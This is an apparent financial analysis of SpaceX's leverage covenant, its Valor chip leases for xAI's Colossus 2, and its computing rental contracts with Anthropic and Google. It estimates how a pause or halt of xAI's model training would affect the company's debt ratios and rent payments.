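Funded debt is roughly borrowed money, as opposed to unpaid bills and wages. Unrestricted cash is money SpaceX is free to spend. The leverage limit rises to 4.25 for four quarters after a qualifying acquisition of at least $1 billion, which gives a borrower time to absorb what it has bought.

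At the end of March 2026, SpaceX had $29.1 billion of long-term debt, according to Dina, and $15.9 billion of cash and equivalents. It could subtract 85% of the cash, or $13.5 billion, from that debt, leaving $15.6 billion.

The test uses EBITDA for the past four quarters. SpaceX reported adjusted EBITDA of $6.58 billion for 2025. Subtracting the first quarter of 2025 ($1.73 billion) and adding the first quarter of 2026 ($1.13 billion) gives $5.98 billion. Dividing $15.6 billion by that gives a ratio of about 2.6, well below the limit.

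This is an approximation, because SpaceX's published figures may not match the contract's definitions. The largest doubt is whether the contract counted SpaceX's $7.8 billion of short-term marketable securities as cash. If it did, the ratio would have been only 1.5. Bank contracts also commonly let borrowers add one-off costs back to EBITDA, which would lower the ratio further.

SpaceX would have reached the limit if EBITDA had fallen by $1.8 billion, or 30%, with net debt unchanged, or if it had spent $8 billion of its cash with EBITDA unchanged. That was not much room, because SpaceX had agreed to buy radio spectrum from EchoStar, a satellite company, partly by paying up to $8.5 billion toward EchoStar's debts. Paying the full amount from its March cash would have raised the ratio to 3.8. To comply, SpaceX would then have needed the securities to count as cash, or the purchase to qualify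 for the higher limit of 4.25.

### Why stopping a loss-making business helps

SpaceX's AI segment had adjusted EBITDA of minus $1.73 billion over the four quarters to March. On these figures, SpaceX without its AI business would have had EBITDA of $7.72 billion and a ratio of about 2.0, and would have passed the test more easily.

The result looks odd because investors value an AI lab for its potential future earnings, while a leverage test covers only the past year. Spending on training a model counts against the borrower until the model brings in revenue. The banks' test therefore rewards SpaceX for cutting that spending, even if doing so hurts its prospects.

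But a training pause would not remove the whole segment, which also includes X's advertising and sales of Grok, and both would continue. A better estimate starts from the segment's $5.1 billion of research and development costs in 2025. Some of this was depreciation on chips or share-based pay, which adjusted EBITDA excludes. The whole segment had $3.57 billion of depreciation and amortization and $1.06 billion of share-based pay that year. Even if all of that had been part of research and development, about $0.5 billion of other research costs would remain. So a pause that ended all research and development would have added between $0.5 billion and $5.1 billion a year to EBITDA, and lowered the March ratio to between 2.4 and 1.4.

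A real pause would save less, because the lab would keep some researchers to maintain the models it sells. The lab would also incur new costs, such as severance pay and losses on chips it no longer needs. SpaceX's adjusted EBITDA excludes restructuring charges and impairments, which are write-downs of assets that have lost value. If the contract also excludes them, SpaceX could write off a whole data center without changing the ratio.

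A pause would also help by keeping net debt, the other half of the formula, lower. Buying chips doesn't reduce EBITDA, but it uses up cash. For every $1 billion that SpaceX doesn't spend on chips, its net debt under the test is $850 million lower than it would have been. The AI segment's capital spending was $12.7 billion in 2025, so this effect could easily be larger than the savings on research. Before its listing, SpaceX told investors that it could reduce capital spending on AI if it needed fewer data centers, and move the money to its other businesses.

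### When revenue goes and costs stay

The ratio improves only if costs fall by more than revenue. In 2024, before its rapid growth, the AI segment had revenue of $2.6 billion, nearly all from X's advertising, subscriptions and data licensing. If SpaceX had lost that much yearly revenue after March 2026 and cut no costs, its ratio would have reached 4.6 even with no change in net debt.

| Case, using figures for March 31, 2026 | EBITDA | Ratio |
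|---|---|---|
| As reported | $5.98 billion | 2.6 |
| AI segment's loss removed | $7.72 billion | 2.0 |
| $0.5 billion of Grok and other xAI revenue lost, no costs cut | $5.48 billion | 2.9 |
| $2.6 billion of AI segment revenue lost, no costs cut | $3.36 billion | 4.6 (breach) |

The third row approximates a full halt by xAI alone, using the revenue xAI expected for 2025. SpaceX would have passed the leverage test comfortably even if the halt had saved it no money. It would have failed only if it had also lost X's revenue, and advertisers would have no obvious reason to leave X if Grok were withdrawn.

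The breach in the last row would also take time to appear, because the test covers four quarters. If SpaceX lost $655 million of revenue each quarter and its cash fell by the same amount, the ratio would be about 3.0 after one quarter and 3.6 after two. It would exceed the limit after the third, at 4.3. During those nine months SpaceX could cut costs or sell shares to reduce its net debt.

By autumn, these figures were out of date. Stanciuc reported that SpaceX's AI revenue was $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of the company's $14.58 billion total. Much of the growth came from renting out computing power. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). This was SpaceX's second such agreement with an AI competitor within weeks.

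Rental income has an unusually large effect on this test. Chips are the main cost of providing computing power, and when SpaceX owns them, their cost appears as depreciation, which EBITDA excludes. Google's contract is worth about $11 billion a year. If power, buildings and staff cost a quarter of that (a share invented for illustration), the contract would add $8.3 billion to yearly EBITDA, more than SpaceX's total EBITDA in 2025. The AI segment used to raise the leverage ratio, but it probably now lowers it.

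If SpaceX stopped training its own models, its tenants would have no reason to stop paying, and it could offer them the chips it no longer needed. A halt by the whole industry would be different, because the tenants are also AI developers. The Primer Desk, a site that analyzes company filings, reports that either party can end SpaceX's cloud contracts on 90 days' notice, while SpaceX cannot cancel the capital commitments behind them. If its tenants all gave notice in the same month, SpaceX could lose most of its rental income within one quarter and still have to pay for the chips. Without cost cuts, the loss of a single quarter's AI revenue at the autumn level would exceed SpaceX's adjusted EBITDA for the whole year to March.

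### The test with the latest debt and cash

On September 30 SpaceX had $51.3 billion of cash and equivalents. If its other financings had not changed much, its debt was probably about $34 billion, made up of the $25 billion of notes and the $9.1 billion of its March debt that was left once the bridge loan was gone. The 85% of cash that it could subtract came to $43.6 billion, which was more than the debt. Its ratio was therefore below zero, and it would have passed the test with almost any EBITDA. Even a full halt by every lab would probably not have caused a breach then.

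This margin came from shareholders' money, which SpaceX was spending quickly. Dina puts cash on hand at $100.8 billion in mid-June, about twice the September figure, although the earlier total may include securities that the later one leaves out. The chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, expected capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter alone, according to The Express Tribune. The chip leases will then add to the debt. The table shows the yearly EBITDA, in billions of dollars, that SpaceX would need to pass the leverage test after each of these steps. It makes the deliberately harsh assumption that SpaceX spends $40 billion, receives no cash from its businesses in the meantime and raises no other money.

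| Case | Debt | Cash | Debt minus 85% of cash | EBITDA needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2026 | 34.1 | 51.3 | −9.5 | None |
| After the fourth quarter's capital spending | 34.1 | 11.3 | 24.5 | 6.5 |
| All chip leases running, without that spending | 77.7 | 43.6 | 40.6 | 10.8 |
| Capital spending and all chip leases | 77.7 | 3.6 | 74.6 | 19.9 |

SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses together had adjusted EBITDA of $7.7 billion in the year to March. That would be enough to pass the leverage test in the second row of the table but not in the last two. With all the leases running, the AI segment would have to contribute at least $3.1 billion a year, or $12.2 billion if SpaceX had also spent its cash. SpaceX would have had more room under the test in March without its AI business, but by late 2027 it may need that business to pass, unless Starlink's earnings grow substantially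 first.

The leverage ratio depends heavily on whether the leases count as funded debt. Bank contracts usually count finance leases, which are leases that amount to a purchase, and the right to buy the chips for a nominal sum makes these look like finance leases. secwatch.observer used that term for the October version, although Second Order by TKN notes that SpaceX has not said how it will book the signed version. If SpaceX treated the payments as ordinary rent, its debt would not rise, but EBITDA would fall by more than $12 billion a year once every lease was running, which would hurt the ratio more than counting the leases as debt.

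### What a breach would cost SpaceX

If SpaceX failed the test, its banks would have little to demand. With the bridge loan gone, the revolver is the only contract known to contain the test, and SpaceX had not drawn on it at last report. The banks could cancel the line and ask for cash to cover any letters of credit they had issued, which the contract limits to $2 billion for performance guarantees and $150 million for financial ones. The danger would be greater if the default allowed the lessor or the noteholders to act under a cross-default clause, but the wording of those clauses is not public.

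If SpaceX decided on a full halt and expected to fail the leverage test at the next quarter's end, it could probably avoid a breach by canceling the revolver first. Borrowers can usually cancel an unused credit line on a few days' notice, and the covenants end with it. SpaceX would, however, lose a source of emergency cash at a bad time.

SpaceX could not give up the chip lease so easily. How much it owed would depend heavily on when it halted, since rent on each batch starts only with its own schedule. If it halted before the first deliveries, it might owe much less than the $51.3 billion maximum. It is not public whether SpaceX may refuse equipment that the lessor has not yet bought. Second Order by TKN points out that a late delivery only postpones the payments.

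If SpaceX halted once every batch was running, it would owe about $3.2 billion of rent a quarter at first, plus $0.37 billion of interest on the notes. Its rocket and satellite businesses had combined adjusted EBITDA of $1.74 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If the AI segment brought in nothing and cost nothing beyond the rent, SpaceX would be short by about $1.8 billion a quarter, before any spending on rockets and satellites and any payments on its other financings. It could cover that gap for longer than the leases last with $43.6 billion in cash, but for only about six months with $3.6 billion. In the second case, the lease's events of default would matter long before the notes came due.

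## The vehicle that buys chips and leases them to xAI

About $9.0 billion of the $29.1 billion that SpaceX owed in March 2026 was for chips that an investment fund owns and leases to xAI. The chips are for Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in the Memphis area. Valor Equity Partners, a large investor in Musk's companies, manages the fund, and Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. SpaceX's subsidiaries have agreed to pay $20.2 billion in rent under three leases, and they would almost certainly still owe it if xAI stopped training models.

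### How the money moves

The fund is called Valor Compute Infrastructure, or VCI. Nvidia, which makes the chips, invested in it alongside many of Valor's institutional investors, according to Apollo's *GPU Lease Financing to Support xAI’s Second Data Center* (2026).

Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2* describes a new SPV that raised $5.4 billion to buy chips in early 2026. Investors led by Valor contributed $1.9 billion, and lenders led by Apollo lent $3.5 billion through notes that pay 7.375% a year and fall due in February 2031. The SPV leased the chips for five years to CTC, the xAI subsidiary that also bought the Memphis site. The lenders have the first claim on the SPV's assets, so they ordinarily receive their interest and principal before the investors receive anything. When the lease ends, the SPV still owns the chips and can sell them or rent them out again.

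The lenders seem to have cared more about who guaranteed the rent than about the chips. Apollo bought the first $3.5 billion of debt in December 2025 at about 99 cents on the dollar, with an interest rate of roughly 10%, according to Private Equity Wire. After SpaceX acquired xAI, that debt traded as high as 106 cents. Apollo had sold about half of it to clients, and its paper gain on the rest was about $120 million. The February notes financed chips of about the same total price but pay 7.375%. Chips could hardly have become much better collateral in two months, so SpaceX's stronger credit probably explains most of the higher price and lower rate.

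### The October plan and what closed

In October 2025 the press reported a plan for a vehicle that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for five years, funded by about $7.5 billion of equity and up to $12.5 billion of debt. The money came in stages instead. The table combines the rent totals and dates that SpaceX discloses with the purchase and debt figures from Apollo and Private Equity Wire.

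| Lease | Date of agreement | Cost of equipment | SPV's debt | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 lease | October 12, amended November 10 | $5.4 billion | $3.5 billion at about 10% | $6.99 billion |
| January 2026 lease | January, amended February 18 | $5.4 billion | $3.5 billion at 7.375% | $6.63 billion |
| April 2026 lease | April 24 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | $6.59 billion |

Apollo's announcement of January 7, 2026, almost certainly concerns the 2025 lease, because Apollo bought that lease's debt in December and the next batch of debt in February. By the end of February, VCI had about $7.0 billion of debt and $3.8 billion of equity, which together were a little over half of the $20 billion in the October plan. If the equipment under the April lease cost about the same as each earlier batch, the three purchases came to roughly $16 billion.

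Three separate sums involving xAI are close to $20 billion. The October plan was to put about that much into the vehicle, while the $20.2 billion in the leases is rent that xAI pays over several years. The $20 billion that xAI raised in January 2026 came from selling its own shares. The buyers of those shares own part of xAI, while VCI's investors own part of a fund that holds chips. VCI's investors can lose money if xAI stops paying rent, even if xAI's shares hold their value.

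### The terms

Neither SpaceX nor Apollo has disclosed enough about the leases to determine what a halt would cost. The table separates what they have disclosed from what is inferred.

| Term | What is known or likely | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total rent | $20.2 billion, of which $2.8 billion paid by April 30, 2026 | Filing (SpaceX) |
| Length | Five years | Filing for the April lease, Apollo for the January lease, press reports of the plan for the 2025 lease |
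| Guarantor | SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries | Filing (SpaceX) |
| Right to buy the chips | None disclosed; a right to buy them cheaply is unlikely | Inference from Valor's forecasts |
| Cost of leaving early | Not disclosed; probably close to the value of the remaining rent | Common practice |
| Events of default | Not disclosed; probably missed rent after a few days' grace, and insolvency of CTC or the guarantor | Common practice |

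The guarantor's identity matters because SpaceX is a much stronger company than xAI was. SpaceX reports that X.AI Corp., the main xAI company, guaranteed "certain of" CTC's obligations under the 2025 lease. Apollo says SpaceX itself guarantees the January lease. It is not public whether SpaceX has since added its own guarantee to the 2025 lease. The December debt's rise in price suggests that investors expected SpaceX to support it, but they could have expected this without a legal promise.

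Longport's *PE giant Apollo provides $3 billion in financing to purchase NVIDIA chips* reports that the main forecast in Valor's sales pitch assumed the chips would sell after five years for a quarter of their purchase price, giving investors a return of over 22% a year. That forecast would make little sense if xAI could then take the chips for a nominal sum, as SpaceX can at the end of the lease it signed with an Apollo affiliate in December 2026. If xAI has a right to buy the chips, the price is probably close to market value.

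SpaceX's payments suggest that much of the rent is paid at the start of the lease. Its subsidiaries paid Valor $885 million in 2025, although the lease ran for only about two months of that year. SpaceX recorded $66 million of interest on the lease in 2025, so the other $819 million or so apparently reduced the debt. If so, SpaceX first recorded a debt of about $5.3 billion, close to the price of the chips, and had paid off about 15% of it by the end of the year. It paid another $857 million in the first two months of 2026, as the January lease was starting, according to Fortune (2026).

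A lab that halts soon after signing such a lease has therefore already spent a large sum it probably can't recover. If xAI had stopped training at the end of 2025, the $885 million would have equaled about seventeen months of interest on the notes and loans it sold in June.

### Why the rent appears as debt

SpaceX records the leases as failed sale-leasebacks because control of the chips never passed to the SPVs. "Failed" is an accounting term here and doesn't mean the deals went wrong. SpaceX keeps the chips on its books and treats the cash from the sale as a loan.

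SpaceX explains that CTC's leases would have counted as finance leases. A lease counts as one if it meets any of several tests, one of which is whether the present value of the rent reaches a certain share of the equipment's value, commonly 90%. If CTC paid the January lease's total rent of $6.63 billion in equal quarterly amounts, the present value at a 10% discount rate would be about $5.17 billion, or 96% of the chips' price. An early payment would raise that figure. The rent alone was probably enough to make this a finance lease, even without a right to buy the chips.

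Fortune writes that CTC sold the chips to Valor and leased them back, while Apollo describes an SPV that buys directly from the manufacturer. Both can be right, because US rules treat a company that controls equipment before a lessor takes it over as having sold it, even if the lessor pays the manufacturer. xAI may have ordered the chips and then passed its orders to the SPV.

Fortune also writes that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, "refused" to accept the deal as a normal lease. SpaceX describes the accounting treatment in its notes without mentioning a dispute, and companies often conclude themselves that a deal isn't a normal lease before an auditor objects.

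VCI keeps debt off SpaceX's balance sheet only in a narrow sense. SpaceX's accounts leave out the SPVs' notes and loans but include what CTC owes the SPVs, which was $9.04 billion on March 31, 2026. That is more than the $7.0 billion the SPVs had borrowed for the first two purchases, because the rent has to repay Valor's investors as well as the lenders. SpaceX recorded $186 million of interest on the leases in the first quarter, 28% of its total interest expense.

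If SpaceX's bank contracts treat the leases as its accounts do, the leases count as funded debt in its leverage test. The April lease came after the March figures and probably added another $4 billion to $5 billion of debt, net of any upfront payment. SpaceX's total debt in September was probably nearer $38 billion than $34 billion, but still less than the $43.6 billion of cash it could subtract.

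### Rent on idle chips

Leases of expensive equipment usually contain a hell-or-high-water clause, in which the lessee, the company that uses the equipment, promises to pay every installment in full whatever happens to the equipment. The rent is still due if chips lose power or sit idle because a lab has stopped training. If the lessee has a complaint against the lessor, it must pay first and sue afterward. Even a government order to stop training would not normally excuse the lessee from paying, since the order would forbid a use of the chips and not the payment of rent.

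Lenders to an SPV want this clause because, apart from a sale of the chips, the rent is their only source of repayment.

US law gives many equipment lessors similar protection even when the contract has no such clause. Almost every state has adopted Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial law. It has a rule for business leases in which the lessor only finances equipment that the lessee has chosen from a supplier. Once the lessee accepts the equipment, it can't revoke its promise to pay, and it has to take any complaint about defects to the supplier. VCI's leases look like this kind of deal.

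Neither SpaceX nor Apollo has disclosed whether the Valor leases contain a hell-or-high-water clause, which would require xAI to keep paying rent whatever happens. Apollo calls them "triple net" leases, meaning that the lessee pays for insurance, maintenance and taxes on top of the rent. xAI would go on paying those costs for idle chips, but the term alone doesn't establish that the leases contain a hell-or-high-water clause.

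Other evidence makes the clause very likely. Apollo described its investment as "downside-protected", and the February notes have a private investment-grade rating, which would be hard to get if the tenant could stop paying. Valor also gave investors a pessimistic forecast in which the chips are worth only their gold, copper and other raw materials after five years. Longport puts the return in that case at nearly 17% a year, which investors could earn only if the tenant had paid the rent in full. The rent on the 2025 lease is about $1.6 billion more than the price of the equipment.

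Chips can also become idle without xAI deciding to halt. In April 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP sued X.AI Corp. and another subsidiary over the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, claiming that the turbines lacked permits required under the Clean Air Act. In May the NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines while the case continued. SpaceX disclosed the suit and said it would defend itself. If a court shut down the turbines and xAI found no other power, xAI would owe rent on idle chips, as it would in a voluntary halt.

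Under Article 2A, the lessee's promise becomes irrevocable only once the lessee accepts the equipment. A lab that halted after signing a lease but before delivery might therefore be able to negotiate a cheaper exit, although the contract could require it to accept the chips or pay damages.

### What the chips would be worth to the lenders

A simplified version of the January lease shows how much protection the chips give. Suppose the SPV spends $5.4 billion on chips and charges rent that repays the full amount over twenty quarters at 7.375% a year, the rate on the February notes. With a quarterly rate r of 1.84%, the rent in millions of dollars is

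5,400 × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−20) ≈ 325

So xAI pays $325 million a quarter, or $6.5 billion in total, slightly less than the $6.63 billion in the actual lease. About $211 million of each payment repays the $3.5 billion of notes with interest, and the other $114 million goes to Valor's investors. This assumes the SPV repays its notes steadily as the rent comes in, which Apollo has not confirmed.

| Time since start | xAI owes the SPV | SPV owes its lenders | Lenders lose money if the chips are worth less than |
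|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $5.40 billion | $3.50 billion | 65% of their price |
| 1 year | $4.47 billion | $2.90 billion | 54% |
| 2 years | $3.47 billion | $2.25 billion | 42% |
| 3 years | $2.40 billion | $1.55 billion | 29% |
| 4 years | $1.24 billion | $0.81 billion | 15% |

SpaceX's actual debt falls at a similar pace to the debt in the example. Excluding the bridge loan, its repayment schedule from March 2026 leaves about $6.8 billion outstanding at the end of 2027. Nearly all of that comes from the 2025 and January 2026 leases, which will have run for about two years by then. The balance is about 63% of the roughly $10.7 billion that SpaceX first recorded for those leases, compared with 64% in the example.

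Now suppose xAI stops paying after two years, when the chips are worth half their original price. The SPV takes them back and sells them for $2.7 billion. It repays its lenders the full $2.25 billion and has $0.45 billion left for Valor's investors, who were still due $1.22 billion. The investors lose the other $0.77 billion unless they can recover it from the guarantor.

If the chips instead lost half their value within a year, selling them would leave the lenders about $0.2 billion short. The lenders would also lose money if the notes required no principal before 2031 and the SPV had already passed the spare rent to its investors. They would then still be owed $3.5 billion after two years, and selling the chips at half their original price would leave them $0.8 billion short. That schedule seems unlikely, because Valor's own main forecast puts the chips at a quarter of their original price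 after five years, or $1.35 billion, which is far too little to repay $3.5 billion.

Whether the chips would lose half their value depends on why xAI stopped. According to Apollo's *The Growing Compute Shortage*, demand from the largest data center operators exceeds existing production capacity, and the spot price of ordinary memory chips has risen about eightfold since early 2025. Apollo lends against chips, so it has an interest in this view. Still, if xAI halted alone during a shortage, other labs would probably want its chips, and the SPV might sell them for well over half their price.

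An industry-wide halt would be much worse for the SPV, because the most likely buyers would have halted too. If the chips sold after two years for a quarter of their original price, they would bring in $1.35 billion. The lenders would be $0.9 billion short, Valor's investors would receive nothing from the sale, and the guarantor would face a claim of about $2.1 billion for this one lease.

### A training pause and a full halt

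The term most likely to bind in a training pause is the duty to pay rent on each due date. After April 2026, SpaceX's subsidiaries still owed $17.4 billion on the three leases. Spread evenly over five years, that is about $290 million a month. A pause would not reduce the rent. It would lower some electricity costs, but xAI has also agreed to rent power equipment from Stateline Power, the joint venture that supplies the site. At the end of 2025, SpaceX had $1.6 billion of future payments on operating leases that had not yet started, including the one with Stateline.

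SpaceX and Apollo have disclosed no requirement that xAI use the chips for training. Apollo's announcement mentions "ongoing model training and development of Grok" only to describe the data center's purpose. xAI could run its existing models on the chips or, if the leases allow it, rent the chips to other companies. The usual duty to keep leased equipment in working order would continue in either case.

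In a full halt, xAI's rent would stay the same, but its revenue from Grok would end. The $500 million that xAI expected to earn in all of 2025 would have covered less than two months of rent on the three leases. xAI could not have paid this rent for long as an independent company with only its shareholders' cash, but SpaceX can. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), SpaceX ended June 2026 with $100 billion in cash and marketable securities. That is nearly six times the rent that remained after April.

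SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses provide a second source of payment. Their adjusted EBITDA in the first quarter of 2026 was about twice the average quarterly rent on the Valor leases. But once all the batches under the December chip lease are running, if SpaceX's AI business earned nothing, the company would be short by about $2.7 billion a quarter after paying rent on both that lease and the Valor leases. Without the Valor leases, the shortfall would be $1.8 billion. If SpaceX had only $3.6 billion of cash by then, it would last about four months with both sets of rent to pay.

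If CTC missed a payment, the SPV would probably have the right, after a short grace period, to end the lease, take back the chips and claim the value of the remaining rent minus whatever the chips sold for. The guarantor would owe that amount. In the example, with chips at half price after two years, it would be $0.77 billion, plus the missed rent and the costs of the sale. SpaceX therefore has little reason to default on purpose while it has cash, because it would lose the chips and still owe much of the rent.

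SpaceX's shareholders, who have included public investors since June, would bear the loss first. Fortune pointed out before the listing that public investors would take on these obligations. If SpaceX could not pay, Valor's investors would lose next, including Nvidia, although it has already been paid for the chips. The lenders, who include Apollo's funds and the clients who bought part of the December debt, would lose money only after Valor's investors had lost their entire share.

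The 2025 lease is the uncertain case. If X.AI Corp. is still its only guarantor, SpaceX could in principle stop supporting xAI and leave Valor to pursue the subsidiary. That would damage SpaceX's standing with its other lenders, and the guarantees on its other leases would remain. A negotiated rent reduction is more plausible, but Gracias would have an interest on both sides, as a SpaceX director and as head of the firm that manages the lessor. The lenders would probably also have to consent, because lower rent would leave less money to repay them.

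## Whether renting out Colossus could cover the payments

xAI could probably stop training Grok and still pay its chip rent, as long as other AI labs kept renting its machines. Anthropic alone pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing power at the two Colossus data centers, about four times the yearly rent on the Valor leases. But Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice, while the leases run until 2030 and 2031.

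### The Anthropic contracts

By the spring of 2026 xAI had more computing power than it could use. It had built Colossus 1 to train Grok, but Fortune (2026) reported in May that Grok "hasn't filled it". The article cited an estimate that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year. That month Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that the deal gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. xAI kept Colossus 2 for its own work.

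The full deal was larger. SpaceX reports that its contracts with Anthropic cover about 325,000 GPUs across both sites, so roughly 105,000 are probably in Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after a lower fee in May and June 2026. SpaceX also says the deal lets it move the capacity back to its own projects if needed.

The first public version of the prospectus, which Willison (2026) quoted on May 20, described contracts that either company could end on 90 days' notice and mentioned no minimum period. The June amendment added that this right begins only after the first three months. Those months have passed, so either company could end the contracts by early March 2027.

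### The Google contract

Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs, according to a June 5 SpaceX filing. SpaceX had to deliver the chips by September 30, with a month's grace. If it missed the extended deadline, Google could end the contract immediately or keep the chips it had received and pay proportionally less, according to PYMNTS, which quotes the filing. Either side can also end the contract with 90 days' notice given after December 31, so Google could ordinarily leave from the end of March 2027.

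Earning Google's fee cost SpaceX more than earning most of Anthropic's. Colossus 1 was already running when Anthropic took it over, but SpaceX had to bring a new cluster online for Google within four months. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* estimates that SpaceX had to spend several billion dollars on the new cluster.

### The price per GPU

Google pays more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic does. The power figures in the table are estimates based on the size of SpaceX's clusters, and the Google column assumes full delivery.

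| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| GPUs | About 325,000 | About 110,000 |
| Fee per GPU per month | $3,850 | $8,360 |
| Fee per GPU per hour | $5.30 | $11.50 |
| Power | About 500 megawatts | About 220 megawatts |
| Yearly fee per megawatt | $30 million | $50 million |

The age of the chips probably explains much of the gap. The first 100,000 GPUs in Colossus 1 were H100s, an older Nvidia model, while Colossus 2 has the newer GB200s and GB300s. If Anthropic pays the same price per chip as Google for its 105,000 chips in Colossus 2, they would account for $878 million of its monthly fee. That would leave $372 million for the 220,000 chips in Colossus 1, or about $2.30 an hour each. Google may also have paid extra to get capacity quickly. According to The Next Web, it described the deal as bridge capacity to meet surging demand for its Gemini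 Enterprise service.

The Valor leases are for chips in Colossus 2, so the $5.30 average may understate what those chips could earn. SpaceX has been adding chips there in clusters of about 110,000. If each of Valor's $5.4 billion purchases paid for one such cluster, the chips cost about $49,000 each, including servers, and xAI's rent under the January lease is about $1,000 per chip per month. If power and other running costs add the same amount again, xAI would break even renting the chips out at about $2.70 an hour. Prices could therefore fall to about half of Anthropic's average before xAI lost money on the leased chips.

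### The fees against the rent

The remaining Valor rent comes to about $3.5 billion a year if spread evenly. Anthropic's yearly fee is 4.3 times that, but SpaceX also has to cover the cost of running the data centers from that fee.

SpaceX doesn't publish the running costs of its data centers separately. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 500 megawatts of electricity would cost about $350 million a year. Staff, repairs and networking would add to that. SpaceX's whole AI segment, which includes Grok's researchers and all of X, had costs of $1.43 billion in the first quarter of 2026, excluding depreciation, share-based pay and restructuring. At that rate, the segment costs $5.7 billion a year, which is a rough ceiling on the data centers' running costs. If Anthropic's fee had to cover all of that, $9.3 billion would remain, or 2.7 times the Valor rent.

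The second-quarter results support this. AI revenue rose from $0.8 billion in the first quarter to $2.6 billion as the rental business began, and the segment's operating loss fell from $2.47 billion to $1.26 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The loss therefore shrank by about two-thirds of the added revenue, even after depreciation.

Some estimates make the business look better than it is. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* calculates that SpaceX could recoup its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month of Anthropic's payments. It uses a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt from an earlier draft of the prospectus, or about $1.2 billion for the first two clusters of Colossus 2. That figure can't include the chips, since Valor's first two purchases alone came to $10.8 billion. Adding chips at that price would make the payback time nearly ten months, before running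 costs. Also, most of the chips Anthropic rents are in the other data center, not Colossus 2.

The chip lease that SpaceX signed on December 1 changes the comparison much more. If the lessor buys all $51.3 billion of equipment, the rent will be about $12.5 billion in the first full year, on top of the Valor rent. The table's figures are in billions of dollars a year. Except in the second row, they assume that running costs take a quarter of the fees, a share invented for illustration.

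| Tenants and leases | Fees | Running costs | Left for rent | Chip rent | Times covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic; Valor leases | 15.0 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Anthropic; Valor leases; all AI segment costs | 15.0 | 5.7 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic and Google; Valor leases | 26.0 | 6.5 | 19.5 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| Anthropic and Google; all leases | 26.0 | 6.5 | 19.5 | 16.0 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic; all leases | 15.0 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 16.0 | 0.7 |

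The last two rows include no income from the new chips. SpaceX presumably expects them to earn a good deal, since MarketWatch describes chip rental as the rapidly growing part of its AI business. But with the new lease, SpaceX needs both of its large tenants, or replacements for them, to cover its chip rent from rental income alone.

### How much more a pause would free

Anthropic and Google pay these fees while xAI continues training. SpaceX was training Grok-5, its next large model, at Colossus 2, so a training pause would free more machines for it to rent out.

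SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of June, of which Anthropic's chips probably used about 0.5. At Anthropic's average price, and with a quarter of the fee going to running costs, SpaceX could pay the whole Valor rent by renting out about 160 more megawatts. That is about a ninth of its June capacity, so xAI could have covered the rent by finding other tenants even if Anthropic and Google had never signed. In a full halt, it could also rent out the chips that serve Grok's users, and the lost Grok revenue would be small by comparison.

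Finding a tenant takes time, though, and the Valor rent would fall due in the meantime. A lab with little cash would need to have a tenant ready before it halted development.

### Subletting and claims on the income

SpaceX hasn't disclosed which of the chips it rents out are Valor's, though most of the ones Anthropic rents can't be, because they are in Colossus 1. This hardly affects whether SpaceX can pay the rent on Valor's chips, because it can use income from one data center to pay for chips in the other. It would matter if a lease forbade xAI from letting other companies use the chips.

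Equipment leases commonly bar the lessee from subletting without the lessor's consent. Apollo's summary of the January lease mentions no such limit, but the full lease may contain one. Even then, the limit may not apply to deals like Anthropic's. SpaceX calls them "Cloud Services Agreements" and sells access to machines it keeps and runs itself, so a lawyer could argue that it is providing a service, not subletting equipment. A careful lessor would have written the lease to cover both. But Valor would have little reason to refuse consent, because the customer's payments would make the lessee more likely to keep paying rent.

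None of SpaceX's disclosed debts gives lenders a claim on the fees from Anthropic or Google. The revolver and the notes are unsecured. The collateral for the Apollo-led debt belongs to Valor's SPV, but Anthropic pays its fees to SpaceX. The lessors could have a claim on the income, because leases that permit subletting often assign the subtenant's rent to the lessor as extra security, but the full leases are not public.

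If SpaceX hasn't pledged the fees to a lender, it can spend them on rockets instead of chip rent, and no lender can collect them directly after a default. Companies whose main business is renting out chips often pledge their customer contracts to borrow. SpaceX would have trouble borrowing for five years that way, partly because its bank contracts limit liens and partly because a contract that the customer can cancel in 90 days is weak collateral.

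### How firm the income is

SpaceX's sales figures suggest that little of the income is guaranteed. The two contracts would bring in over $70 billion if they ran to the end, according to a Reuters figure cited by PYMNTS, but in its second-quarter results SpaceX (2026) put the contracted sales from its cloud agreements at $14.1 billion.

The cancellation rights probably explain the difference, since companies generally count only the part of a contract that the customer can't cancel. Anthropic seems to have paid about $1.5 billion for May and June. That assumes it was the unnamed customer that supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, as The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* suggests. The earliest Anthropic could leave was in November or at the end of December, depending on when the initial three months began, and by then it would have paid a total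 of $6.5 billion to $9 billion. Google's first six months add $5.5 billion, which brings the total to between $12 billion and $14.5 billion, a range that includes SpaceX's figure.

SpaceX has since come to depend more on these tenants. Its AI revenue passed Starlink's in the third quarter. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes this partly to computing leases. At the full fee, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion that quarter, about half of SpaceX's AI revenue and a quarter of its total revenue.

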